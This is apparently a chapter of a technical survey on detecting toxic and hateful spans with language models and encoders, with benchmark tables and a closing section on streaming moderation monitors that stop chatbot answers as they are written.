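### Copying, counting and quoting

Take the comment "I felt like an idiot for trusting that idiot." Most annotators would mark only the second "idiot", because the first is the writer's joke about himself. A correct answer would look like this under each strategy:

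| Strategy | What the model writes | How a program finds the span |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | `I felt like an idiot for trusting that <toxic>idiot</toxic>.` | Removes the tags and counts the characters before the span |
| Indexing | `39 to 43: toxic` | Reads the positions |
| Matching | `"idiot": toxic` | Searches the comment for the quoted words |

Tagging requires the model to copy the text exactly, but LLMs tend to correct errors as they copy. In the SemEval comment "Youre an idiot.", the insult is at positions 9 to 13. If a model adds the missing apostrophe, the insult moves to positions 10 to 14, and any later spans in the comment would shift too.

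Marking a span by its indices requires counting characters. LLMs process text as tokens and have only indirect information about how many characters each token contains. Semin and colleagues found that some predicted spans started in the middle of a word or lay beyond the end of the text.

Matching gives short answers, but the model can misquote, and even a correct quotation can be ambiguous. In the example, "idiot" matches in two places. The usual remedy is to ask the model which occurrence it is quoting. The model then has to count again, but only to two instead of 39, which is easier.

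The strategies also differ in cost. Semin and colleagues estimate the length of an answer in characters, assuming a three-letter label:

tagging = n + 28m

indexing = 17m

matching = 13 + m × (29 + l)

Here n is the length of the text, m the number of spans and l their average length. The average SemEval training post has 205 characters and 1.39 spans of about 13 characters each, so tagging needs about 244 characters, matching 71 and indexing 24.

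Semin and colleagues compared the strategies on four tasks, none of which involved toxic text. The models had to find names, grammar errors in learners' essays, translation errors, and, in sequences of random words, phrases that fit a rule. The same phrase often appears several times in a sequence. The table gives the character F1 of GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from August 2025, counting a character as correct only if it has the right label.

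| Strategy | Names | Grammar errors | Translation errors | Repeated phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 74.3 | 37.4 | 12.2 | 73.0 |
| Indexing | 38.3 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 48.8 |
| Indexing, with positions printed in the input | 78.9 | 27.1 | 11.3 | 83.2 |
| Matching | 79.0 | 22.4 | 12.1 | 48.4 |
| Matching, with the occurrence number | 79.5 | 26.7 | 12.3 | 76.4 |

Plain indexing did badly on every task. Printing the position before each word in the input doubled the score for names, but smaller models still did worse with it than with the other strategies. Tagging performed most consistently across models. Asking for the occurrence number mattered a lot for repeated phrases but hardly at all for names and translation errors. Toxic spans probably resemble names in this respect, since most are short and a post rarely has more than one or two.

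Reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, can partly make up for poor counting. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's score for names under plain indexing rose from 19.1 to 69.8. In some of its reasoning, the model listed the characters of the input one by one, and it sometimes reached its limit of 16,384 tokens before answering.

### Restricting what the model can write

At each step, an LLM gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the next token is drawn from the high-scoring ones. In constrained decoding, a program first sets the scores of unwanted tokens to minus infinity so they can't be drawn. Developers already used this to guarantee valid JSON and to keep labels within a fixed list, but neither guarantee ensures that a quoted span occurs in the input.

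In January 2026, Semin and colleagues introduced LogitMatch, which adds this guarantee to matching. For "That idiot is a piece of garbage.", it works as follows:

1. The model writes freely until it opens a quotation.
2. The first token of the quotation must occur in the comment. "Piece" is available and "trash" is not.
3. After "piece", the model can write "of" or close the quotation. After "piece of", it can write "garbage" or close.

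The model can therefore return "piece of" or "piece of garbage", but not "pieces of garbage". A model may split a word differently in its output than in the input. If the input contains "garb" and "age" as two tokens, the model may write "garbage" as one, so LogitMatch allows any token that correctly continues the text.

LogitMatch helped most where ordinary matching had misquoted the input. One sentence in the names data contained "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen. Ordinary matching produced "Saint-Gaudens", which a search of the input could not find, while LogitMatch kept the spaces. For Qwen3-8B, the score on grammar errors rose from 12.1 to 17.4, still well below tagging's 27.2, but the score on names fell from 74.1 to 73.3. LogitMatch does not determine which occurrence of a repeated word the model is marking, so it still needs the occurrence number.

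Semin and colleagues tried to constrain tagging in the same way but gave up because of problems with tokens at the edges of the tags. Štulc and Drchal solved these problems in October 2026. Their program keeps a cursor in the input and allows only tokens that continue the text exactly or belong to a valid tag. The cursor gives the position of each tag, so the program can tell which "idiot" is marked when the word is repeated. The model can't finish until it has copied the whole text. Because the program compares bytes instead of whole tokens, a tag can also open or close inside a word, as 22% of the translation errors in their data require. Reasoning models can reason without restriction because the constraint applies only to the final answer.

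Only 56 of the 255,312 constrained answers (0.022%) failed to reproduce the input, in each case because the model never finished its reasoning or ran out of tokens. Without the constraint, 34.6% of tagged answers differed from the input, and Štulc and Drchal discarded all the spans in them. Their third method, a form of matching in which the model quotes each span with a few neighbouring words, lost 8.5% of its spans because the quotations were not in the input.

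A parser that tolerates copying errors can recover much of the same loss. When a copy differs from the input, Semin and colleagues' parser searches for the tagged words near their expected position. Using this parser, they scored 52.9 on grammar errors with unconstrained tagging by Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model. In the stricter tests by Štulc and Drchal, the same model scored 36.3 without the constraint and 50.7 with it. The prompts also differed, so the parser may not explain the whole gap, but a score for unconstrained tagging is hard to interpret without knowing how imperfect copies were handled.

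Both kinds of constraint require access to the model's logits. They do not work with GPT-5-mini or any other model that returns only text.

### Exact copies, wrong words

Štulc and Drchal also tested their method on 1,000 toxic posts, the set where almost half the answer keys are empty. They prompted the model to mark insults, slurs, threats, hate speech, identity attacks and profanity aimed at a person, and to return a post unchanged if nothing in it was toxic. The table shows character F1 pooled over all posts and averaged over three runs.

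| Model | Reasoning | Constrained tagging | Ordinary tagging | Quoting with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | off | 13.2 | 28.7 | 32.5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | on | 13.4 | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | off | 25.3 | 24.9 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 28.7 | 32.6 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 17.4 | 23.3 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | low | 20.0 | 21.2 | 28.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | low | 20.5 | 23.7 | 30.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | medium | 17.0 | 20.3 | 26.4 |
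| gpt-oss-120b | low | 20.6 | 21.9 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | medium | 18.9 | 19.2 | – |

Across the six configurations with all three methods, the average scores were 16.9, 24.2 and 27.9, and the method that never misplaces a span scored lowest. Toxic posts are the exception, since the constraint improved the average tagging score on five other datasets.

The errors suggest why. This table covers the same six configurations.

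| Measure | Answer key | Constrained tagging | Ordinary tagging | Quoting with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spans per post | 0.58 | 1.23 | 0.81 | 1.07 |
| Average length in characters | 6.9 | 22.4 | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| Predicted spans that match exactly | – | 14.8% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
| Predicted spans that overlap nothing in the key | – | 68.8% | 63.4% | 66.8% |
| Key spans missed entirely | – | 30.9% | 47.2% | 37.4% |

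With constrained tagging, the models missed the fewest toxic spans, but they marked twice as many spans as the key contains, and their spans were longer. Štulc and Drchal suggest that the model passes every candidate word as it copies the text and tends to open a tag when in doubt. Discarding failed copies probably also helped ordinary tagging. A discarded copy counts as an answer with no spans, which is correct when the key is empty, so discarding often removed false alarms. On toxic posts, the constraint lowered the score of the smallest model, Gemma 4 E2B, the most. That model was also poor at copying, and on names the constraint raised its score from 11.3 to 56.4.

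About two thirds of the predicted spans overlapped nothing in the key, whichever method the models used, and better formatting can't fix that. Larger models and more reasoning didn't reliably fix it either. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss scored almost the same as the 20-billion one, and more reasoning lowered the scores of both. The two highest scores in the table came from small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E2B.

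These results don't establish that the models fail to recognize insults. Some posts with an obvious insult have no spans marked in the answer key, so a model can lose precision for a reasonable answer. The prompt's definition also differed from the instructions that the original raters received, and Štulc and Drchal used one prompt for all models without tuning it. They also didn't train an encoder on the same posts, so there is no direct baseline for the scores.

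### LLMs against trained encoders

Two studies compared LLMs with encoders trained on the same kind of annotation. The encoders did better in both, by a margin that varied with the output format requested.

For GUS, Powers and colleagues had the model return a list with one entry per token, so it had to keep its place in the text without writing out the words. They fine-tuned four LLMs from 2024 and also gave one, Llama 3.3 70B, worked examples in the prompt. Phi-3.5 Mini has no scores because it did not reliably return machine-readable lists. The researchers left a text out of the F1 score if its list had the wrong length. The last column excludes the neutral class, whose inclusion raises the published average.

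| Model | Usable lists, of 374 | Published macro-F1 | Mean F1 of the three bias labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUS-Net (BERT) | 374 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 216 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B, fine-tuned | 204 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 54 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 5 examples | 169 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 10 examples | 148 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The LLM scores are inflated in one way, because they cover only the usable lists. Fine-tuned Llama 3.3 had a recall of 0.62 for stereotypes on the 216 texts where it returned a usable list. Counting its other 158 answers as blank would lower its recall to about 0.36, if stereotypes are equally common in both groups of texts.

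Checking the length of the tag list doesn't catch every formatting error. The correct tags for "That idiot is a piece of garbage." are O B O O B I I O. If a model adds an O at the start and drops one at the end, it returns O O B O O B I I. The list has the right length, but it now marks "is", "of", "garbage" and the full stop. Slips like this could explain why fine-tuned Llama 3.3 had a recall of only 0.39 on neutral tokens, meaning it failed to label most harmless words as harmless. Training may also have been too short, since the LLMs had one pass through the data while the encoders had up to 20.

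Semin and colleagues report that tag lists without words had already given worse results than markers in a copy of the text during the development of GPT-NER, a method for finding names with an LLM.

Powers and colleagues also asked the fine-tuned models to describe bias in ordinary sentences. Llama 3.3 found a generalization, unfairness and a stereotype in "Young men are always causing trouble." Phi-3 Medium identified the insinuation in "He's really articulate for someone from that neighborhood." But the paper gives only four such examples. In one, Llama 3.2 found no bias in a sentence about women in an office discussing improvements, which looks correct, yet the paper lists it as a failure. The GUS comparison is good evidence against asking for bare tag lists, though it shows little about whether LLMs can find biased words.

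TRuST is a better test of that. Atil and colleagues had models copy the text and put toxic words in double square brackets, or answer "all sentence" if the whole text was toxic but no particular words were. They scored spans only on the toxic texts, about 465 of the 982 in the test set. The encoder was SpanBERT, a version of BERT designed to represent spans, fine-tuned on the human-annotated training data. The LLMs date from 2024 and early 2025.

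| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, step-by-step prompt | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step-by-step prompt | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Llama 70B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
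| o4-mini | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

SpanBERT still had the highest score, but GPT-4o came within 0.05 of it without training on the data. The other LLMs differed more in how much text they marked than in how often they were right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had the same precision, but Sonnet found twice as many of the toxic words.

Prompting the models to reason step by step helped Llama 3.1 70B a lot and Sonnet a little, but it hurt GPT-4o and cut the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 0.48 to 0.26. Giving them training examples similar to the input text was more useful. One example was enough to improve both Llama models, but Sonnet needed at least two. Even with examples, no LLM beat SpanBERT.

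About 35% of the test spans cover the whole sentence, and most models, including SpanBERT, did much better on these than on shorter spans. An LLM can get them right by answering "all sentence", without copying any text or choosing boundaries. These spans may also have a large effect on the overall score. For the LLMs, F1 is almost always the harmonic mean of the reported precision and recall, which suggests that Atil and colleagues pooled the words of all texts. A 20-word sentence would then count as much as 20 one-word insults, and a model could raise its recall considerably by answering "all sentence" more often. The distilled Llama had the highest recall in the table but was among the worst at finding shorter spans, which a moderator would most want highlighted.

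### Linking targets and arguments

The newest models covered here with published scores on hateful spans are from 2026. Lyu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro on tuples, which link each target to the words about it (the argument). With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 62.10 on Chinese arguments when overlapping spans counted (soft scoring) but 18.87 when spans had to match exactly (hard scoring), so its main difficulty with arguments was finding their exact boundaries. Linking arguments to the right target and label was harder, and most of its triples were wrong even under soft scoring.

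SPAR-Hate, the pipeline that Lyu and colleagues propose, replaces the single prompt with four stages:

1. An LLM divides the post into short units, each about one target and one intention.
2. The LLM reads each unit three times, with prompts that ask it to judge as a victim, a platform moderator and a cultural bystander. Each reading returns candidate tuples, and each argument must be an exact quotation from the unit. For Chinese, the bystander prompt also includes slang definitions from a dictionary of 829 entries.
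3. A program discards weak candidates, groups similar ones and ranks the groups. An LLM acting as auditor settles conflicts and trims the boundaries.
4. A program collects the results for the whole post.

One Chinese post says that it is actually Beijingers who spread the claim that Henan people steal manhole covers. In the moderator reading, the target was Henan people. In the other two, the target was Beijingers and the argument was that they spread the claim. The auditor's answer agreed with those two and matches the answer key.

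The table gives F1 for complete triples, as percentages. Dance, a rival pipeline originally for sentiment analysis, also divides a text into groups before extracting tuples.

| System | Chinese, exact | Chinese, overlapping | English, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one prompt with examples | 10.60 | 31.47 | 2.61 |
| GPT-5.4, Dance | 13.63 | 33.99 | 7.75 |
| GPT-5.4, SPAR-Hate | 13.32 | 34.38 | 15.81 |
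| DeepSeek-v4-Pro, one prompt with examples | 10.75 | 31.09 | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro, SPAR-Hate | 13.01 | 32.88 | 13.33 |
| Qwen3-14B, one prompt without examples | 7.65 | 23.93 | 11.06 |
| Qwen3-14B, SPAR-Hate | 8.71 | 24.97 | 18.68 |

SPAR-Hate improved on the single prompt everywhere, but on Chinese text it was no better than Dance at exact triples. The English gains are larger and harder to interpret. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, scored four times as high as GPT-5.4 with a single prompt. It is unlikely to understand English hate speech better. More plausibly, the larger models followed different conventions from the annotators, for example in how they wrote down a target that the post leaves unnamed. Much of SPAR-Hate's gain in English may come from its detailed instructions about such conventions.

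Lyu and colleagues also tested whether the three roles matter. When they ran a generic prompt three times and kept the later stages, GPT-5.4's exact score fell from 15.81 to 7.35 in English but barely changed in Chinese, from 13.32 to 13.03. Putting all three roles into one prompt gave 8.18 in English. In tests with Qwen3-14B, removing any single role lowered the exact-triple score by at most 1.5 points in either language. Separate readings with specific instructions seem to help, but the particular roles probably matter less.

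The pipeline is slow, taking 499 minutes to process 800 English posts, or about 37 seconds each, with Qwen3-14B on two consumer graphics cards. Lyu and colleagues reduced the computation by training a 4-billion-parameter model on records of the pipeline's work. It scored 18.50 on exact English triples and 8.33 on exact Chinese ones, almost as high as the pipeline's own scores. They did not run a full comparison with systems trained on the human annotations, so it's unclear whether a trained encoder would do better.

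Getting a whole post right is rarer still. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, SPAR-Hate returned exactly the annotated set of tuples for 141 of 1,605 Chinese posts (8.8%) and 20 of 800 English ones (2.5%). Its most common remaining error was returning an argument that was too long. In one English post, the annotated argument is a two-word insult, and the pipeline returned those two words plus the next four.

### Disagreement with the key and disagreement between people

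The spans LLMs mark differ from the answer keys partly because annotators ordinarily disagree with one another. In 2025, Kasner and colleagues compared LLMs with people on span annotation tasks that included marking translation errors and propaganda techniques. The LLMs agreed only moderately with the human annotators, but they made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowdworkers. The study did not cover toxic language, but marking it takes a similar kind of judgement, and the people who annotated the SemEval posts and TRuST also agreed only moderately with each other.

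A small check by Lyu and colleagues is consistent with this. Two reviewers judged the pipeline's final tuples for 60 Chinese units without seeing the answer key. One accepted 72%, and the two agreed on 82%. The sample deliberately included difficult units, so the acceptance rate is not an estimate for the whole dataset. It is still far above the exact F1 scores of 8 to 14 for triples, and many answers that fail an exact match are probably acceptable to a reader.

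This makes LLMs more useful for proposing spans than their scores suggest. Štulc and Drchal recommend constrained tagging as an aid for human annotators, who can reject a wrong span more easily than they can notice a missing one. On the toxic posts, constrained tagging missed 31% of the annotated spans, compared with 37% for quoting and 47% for ordinary tagging. But annotators would have to reject many spans, and in other annotation experiments, model suggestions strongly influenced the labels people chose.

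## Testing a detector on other sources, other definitions and unfinished text

Researchers usually take their test texts at random from the same collection as the training texts. The winning SemEval system, for instance, was trained and tested on Civil Comments posts whose raters had followed the same instructions. Running a detector on another forum, under another definition or on a chatbot's output changes the source of the text, the labelling instructions or both, and each change needs its own test.

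### Posts from another platform

To test detectors on a new source, Schouten and colleagues used two datasets, SemEval's Civil Comments posts and HateXplain's posts from Twitter and Gab. They trained and tuned each system on one dataset and tested it on both. The systems were BERT taggers, word lists built from the training posts, and a BERT classifier whose decisions they traced to individual words using four explanation techniques. They also tested ready-made word lists, which need no training: two versions of HurtLex, a multilingual list of offensive words, and two versions of a list that Wiegand and colleagues published in 2018.

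The table shows F1 on toxic posts, scored under the SemEval rule for empty answer keys. The last row is derived from the share of toxic posts with empty keys.

| System | HateXplain posts, same source | HateXplain posts, trained on SemEval | SemEval posts, same source | SemEval posts, trained on HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tagger | 74.9 | 42.7 | 64.4 | 25.7 |
| Word list from training posts | 64.7 | 24.6 | 59.8 | 13.6 |
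| Classifier with integrated gradients | 54.0 | 34.2 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Wiegand list, shorter version | 47.4 | 47.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Wiegand list, longer version | 44.9 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| Marking nothing | 3.2 | 3.2 | 19.7 | 19.7 |

When the tagger was tested on the dataset it wasn't trained on, its score fell by 43% in one direction and 60% in the other. After training on HateXplain, it scored only six points higher on SemEval posts than a program that marks nothing, and the word list built from HateXplain scored lower than that program. Both versions of the Wiegand list beat the tagger on unfamiliar posts. Schouten and colleagues conclude that ready-made lists are the best choice for new sources, which is a little too general, because both versions of HurtLex scored below the tagger on HateXplain. The better version of the Wiegand list was the shorter one on HateXplain and the longer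 one on SemEval, so someone with a new forum and no annotated posts from it would not know which list to pick.

The researchers also categorized a sample of 75 errors for each method on each dataset. On SemEval posts, 32% of the tagger's errors involved missing an openly toxic word, compared with 2% for the longer Wiegand list. The list's most common fault there was matching words inside other words, such as "lame" in "blame", which accounted for 31% of its errors. On HateXplain, the shorter list often marked only part of a toxic word, such as "stupid" in "stupidity". Better matching rules could fix many of these mistakes.

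Part of the tagger's drop in performance has causes other than language. HateXplain's annotators and SemEval's followed different instructions, so the same prediction can be correct under only one dataset's standard. Schouten and colleagues judged the reference annotation doubtful in 41% of the sampled HateXplain errors and 24% of the SemEval ones. The experiment can't separate these causes, and it covers one encoder model from 2018 and two datasets.

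A test on a new source can separate the effect of unfamiliar language from the effect of different annotation rules. It needs a few hundred posts from that source, annotated once under the rules of the detector's training data and once under the rules its future users want. The first score shows how well the detector copes with unfamiliar language, and the gap between the two scores shows how much the change of rules lowers the score. The results should also include scores for a ready-made word list and for a baseline that marks no spans.

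### Another definition of bias

Powers and colleagues ran two experiments on transfer between GUS, which marks three kinds of social bias, and BABE, which marks slanted words in news. The results seem to contradict each other.

In one experiment, Powers and colleagues re-annotated BABE's sentences with the GUS labels, trained a tagger on them and tested it on GUS. The tagger had a precision of 0.02, a recall of 0.22 and an F1 of 0.05, whereas the tagger trained on GUS had an F1 of 0.80. The researchers attribute the drop to BABE's narrower subject matter and smaller size. Size is an unlikely reason, since their table lists about 3,700 sentences for each dataset.

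The Hamming loss suggests another explanation. It was 0.26, which with six slots per token means about 1.6 wrong slots per token. Missed labels can account for only part of this, because most tokens in GUS have no label. If the figure follows the paper's definition, the tagger must have added roughly one wrong label per token. Training on news is unlikely to teach a tagger to mark almost everything, and a fault in the labels, the thresholds or the training is at least as plausible. A score for the same tagger on unseen BABE sentences would help, but it is missing. A good score would mean that the tagger had learned something that GUS does not reward, while a bad one would mean that training had failed and that the 0.05 could not be used to judge transfer.

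The experiment does not test BABE's own annotations, because the tagger learned from labels that Powers and colleagues' pipeline produced.

The other experiment ran in the opposite direction, applying the GUS-trained tagger to BABE's sentences. The researchers merged the tagger's three labels into one. For each sentence, they compared the share of tokens the tagger marked with the share of words BABE's experts had marked. The correlation was 0.42 (0.39 when computed on ranks), and they take this as evidence that the tagger has learned a transferable notion of bias.

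This comparison ignores which words are marked. If an expert marks "crushed" and "mob" in "Police crushed a mob after midnight", a tagger that marks "Police" and "midnight" has the same density but no correct words. The correlation of 0.42 is also modest, since it means that one density accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. Sentence length could produce some of it. One marked word, right or wrong, is 20% of a five-word sentence but 3% of a thirty-word one, so both densities tend to be higher in short sentences. Powers and colleagues also grouped sentences by the number of predicted spans and took the minimum in each group, which makes the figure hard to compare with an ordinary correlation across sentences.

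So the GUS-trained tagger can probably distinguish more loaded news sentences from less loaded ones to some extent, but we don't know whether it marks the loaded words. To test this, its word-level F1 against BABE's expert marks could be compared with the F1 from marking every word and the F1 of a tagger trained on BABE. An annotator who knows both sets of rules could then review a sample of the disagreements. If the tagger marks "teenagers" in a sweeping claim, for example, BABE's rules count that as an error but GUS's rules don't, so retraining it on more GUS data would not help.

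### Ordinary posts and the names of groups

Most posts that a detector processes on a live platform are harmless, but SemEval's data contains no harmless posts, so a system could win the competition and still highlight text in half of all ordinary comments.

Schouten and colleagues added enough harmless Civil Comments posts to make up half of the data. The BERT tagger trained on SemEval marked nothing in 51% of the harmless posts, compared with 22% for the longer Wiegand list and 6% for the larger version of HurtLex.

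The usual remedy is to have a classifier filter out harmless posts before the span detector marks any words. With a BERT classifier in front, the tagger, which was trained only on toxic posts, marked no words in 94.8% of the harmless comments, up from 51%. Its F1 on toxic posts fell only from 64.4 to 63.9.

The two-step system may still highlight too many harmless comments when toxic ones are rare. Raters judged only about 1.5% of Civil Comments posts toxic. At that rate, 10,000 comments would include 150 toxic and 9,850 harmless ones. The tagger alone would highlight words in about 4,800 of the harmless comments, and the two-step system would do so in about 510. Even if the two-step system also found all 150 toxic comments, more than three quarters of the comments it highlighted would be harmless. Results on the balanced test set don't show this problem because toxic comments are much more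 common there.

The classifier also has to work on the new source. When Schouten and colleagues trained it on HateXplain and used it on SemEval's comments, the longer Wiegand list marked nothing in 96% of harmless comments, but its F1 on toxic comments fell from 46.1 to 23.4 and its recall from 73.7 to 19.9. The list had not changed, so the classifier must have filtered out most of the toxic comments. The classifier trained on SemEval let through so many of HateXplain's harmless posts that the tagger still marked something in about half of them. A team adopting the two-step design should therefore test the classifier on the new source before looking at the spans.

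A particular worry is that a detector can learn to flag group names wherever they appear. Schouten and colleagues found cases like "republican you are not welcome here", where a system marked the target as toxic. Such cases made up only 5.5% of the tagger's sampled errors on HateXplain and 2.2% on SemEval, and even less for the word lists. But the sample seems to have come only from toxic posts, judging by the number of errors they drew from. It is therefore weak evidence about posts that mention a group in passing, where a false alarm does the most damage.

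A direct test is easy to build from neutral sentences with a gap, such as "My neighbour is ___" or "The ___ choir meets on Tuesday". The tester fills the gap with the names of many groups and counts how often the detector marks anything. The rate should be close to zero and, just as importantly, about the same for every group. A second set, with a mild insult added to each sentence, catches detectors that pass by marking nothing.

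### New pairings of targets and insults

Some hostile phrases appear mostly with certain groups, so a model may learn the pairing instead of the phrase. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) looked for this fault in models trained on the PLEAD dataset. PLEAD's annotators tag the parts of a post that matter to a hate speech policy, such as the target, a threat or a dehumanising comparison.

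They first built U-PLEAD, a synthetic counterpart to PLEAD. A grammar combined PLEAD's targets and hostile phrases so that every target appeared with every phrase equally often. Two language models, Vicuna-30B and GPT-3.5, then turned the combinations into about 364,000 posts. They trained Google's Gemma-2-9B to find only the threats. The scores are production F1, which compares the predicted annotation with the correct one piece by piece.

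| Training data | Tested on PLEAD | Tested on U-PLEAD |
|---|---|---|
| PLEAD | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| U-PLEAD | 73.0 | 76.1 |

Every threat in the synthetic test was in the training data of the model trained on PLEAD, but the model missed many of them in new contexts. For example, it detected "should be shot" in a post about one group but missed the same words in a post about Indigenous Australians.

TARGET, their benchmark, goes further, with eight tests of more than 1,000 synthetic posts each. Four concern groups of people:

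- unfamiliar targets with familiar hostile phrases
- familiar targets with unfamiliar hostile phrases
- familiar targets and phrases in posts that reject the hostility in unfamiliar words
- unfamiliar targets with unfamiliar phrases

The other four repeat the pattern with extremist organisations and ideologies and with expressions of support for them. For unfamiliar targets, the researchers chose groups that PLEAD lacks, including veterans, pregnant women, Nepalese people and Hungarians. These groups are unfamiliar only in the sense that they are absent from U-PLEAD, since the training data of the underlying language models certainly included text about Hungarians.

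Gemma and Llama models trained only on PLEAD had a production F1 of about 70 on PLEAD's test posts and about 23 on TARGET. Replacing three quarters of their training posts with synthetic ones raised the TARGET score to about 45. The score for their whole-post labels rose much less, from about 47 to 50. A model can label a post correctly for the wrong reasons, so the span score is the more sensitive measure here.

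The same two language models wrote U-PLEAD and TARGET, so the gain from 23 to 45 after training on U-PLEAD may reflect familiarity with their style as well as any real skill at new pairings. The benchmark also contains errors. The abstract describes about 8,000 manually validated posts, but Calabrese and colleagues report validating only 100 posts per test. An expert found the right label on 76% of them and an entirely accurate annotation tree on 70%. GPT-3.5 had tried to soften the hateful posts in 29% of cases. Because of these errors, even a perfect system could not score near 100, though 45 is well below any ceiling the error rates imply.

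Some tests consist entirely of harmless posts that reject hostility. Span-tagging models trained on synthetic data labelled these posts less accurately than models trained on PLEAD alone. They had become better at recognizing hostile phrases anywhere, including in complaints about someone else's hostility, and a fixed rule then turned those tags into a hateful label. Anyone who tests recall on new pairings should also test on posts of this kind.

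TARGET does not test implied hostility separately. Its grammar puts open and veiled insults in one category, so a model could fail on every veiled insult without the results showing it. ParsHate, the Persian dataset, labels each hateful tweet as explicit or implicit, so the simplest test available is to report recall separately for the two.

### Text that a chatbot is still writing

Chatbots show their answers word by word, so a moderation model that waits for the full answer acts after the user has read it. Newer moderation models therefore label each token as it appears. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one, Qwen3Guard-Stream, which labels tokens as safe, controversial or unsafe.

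These labels look like toxic span annotations, but they mark whether the text so far is reason enough to stop. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Open your neighbour's mailbox and take the letters. Then make yourself some tea." Everything after the harmful advice begins is labelled unsafe, including "tea". A toxic spans key for the same text would be empty, since no word in it is toxic. Scoring one kind of system with the other kind of key would therefore be meaningless.

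The Qwen Team built its training labels from labels on whole responses, in four steps:

1. Cut an unsafe response after each token and have several language models continue it.
2. Judge the completed texts with a moderation model. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, the cut is a candidate.
3. Ask a large language model whether the text up to the cut is already unsafe by itself, to exclude places where the other models merely tended to go wrong.
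4. Take the first token that passes both checks, and give it and every later token the label of the whole response.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, used a cheaper method to label FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses. A language model labels each sentence of a response as harmful or harmless, and the researchers discard any response whose sentence labels contradict its overall label. A program then tags each word's part of speech. In harmful sentences, it marks content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful and function words, such as "the" and "of", as harmless. In the mailbox example, "neighbour", "mailbox" and "letters" would all be marked harmful.

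They chose this rule after inspecting two alternatives, neither of which gave reasonable labels. One asked a strong language model to pick out the words, and the other compared the word probabilities of a censored and an uncensored model. The part-of-speech rule is still crude, since it marks about a third of the words in harmful responses without checking whether a given noun contributes to the harm. It may be good enough for deciding when to stop, but its labels should not be used to score span detectors.

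#### Scoring the whole response

The simplest measure counts a response as flagged if the monitor would have stopped it at any point, then computes the usual F1. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, distinguish this streaming F1 from one that uses only the verdict after the last token. The difference matters because a single false alarm stops a harmless answer. A monitor that classifies 99.9% of harmless tokens correctly will still stop 39% of harmless 500-token answers if its errors are independent.

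Real errors cluster, so the true figure would differ, but the problem is serious enough that designers build in some delay. Qwen3Guard-Stream stops only after two flagged tokens in a row. The monitor that Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm stops after a set number of flagged tokens anywhere in the response. Raising that number from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. Developers should therefore report the stopping rule with the F1 and choose the rule on separate data, as Li and colleagues did.

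Detectors lose some accuracy when they judge unfinished text. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) found in *Predict, Don't React* that the strict 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged 80.4 on six sets of responses, while the version that reads finished answers averaged 83.6. The Qwen Team reports a loss of about two points, but its averages use the better-scoring of two strictness settings on each benchmark.

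Monitors also do worse on text from other sources. The largest monitor by Li and colleagues had an F1 of 97 for harmful responses on FineHarm's test set. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three other sets of responses, where its F1 averaged 74.5.

#### Timing the stop

A monitor can have a perfect F1 even if it flags each harmful answer only at the last word, which is too late to protect anyone. Li and colleagues report that their monitor needed on average only the first 18% of a response, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing where the harm begins. If the harm begins halfway through, stopping at 18% is a guess, perhaps based on the user's question.

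Measuring timing properly requires people to mark where the harm begins. The Qwen Team found that annotators agreed poorly on the exact token, so it asked them for the first unsafe sentence instead and kept the 813 responses on which they were consistent. In about 86% of these, the monitor's first flag fell inside that sentence. On 569 responses that also included the model's longer, messier reasoning, the monitor flagged the problem within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

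Kavumba and colleagues applied their own timing rule to the same 813 responses. A stop is on time if it comes at or before the end of the marked sentence, late if it comes after, and missed if it never comes. The table compares Qwen3Guard-Stream with their monitor, StreamGuard, both with 8 billion parameters. The last column shows the share of harmless responses each model stopped in XSTest, a set in which safe answers superficially resemble unsafe ones.

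| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless responses stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, more cautious training | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

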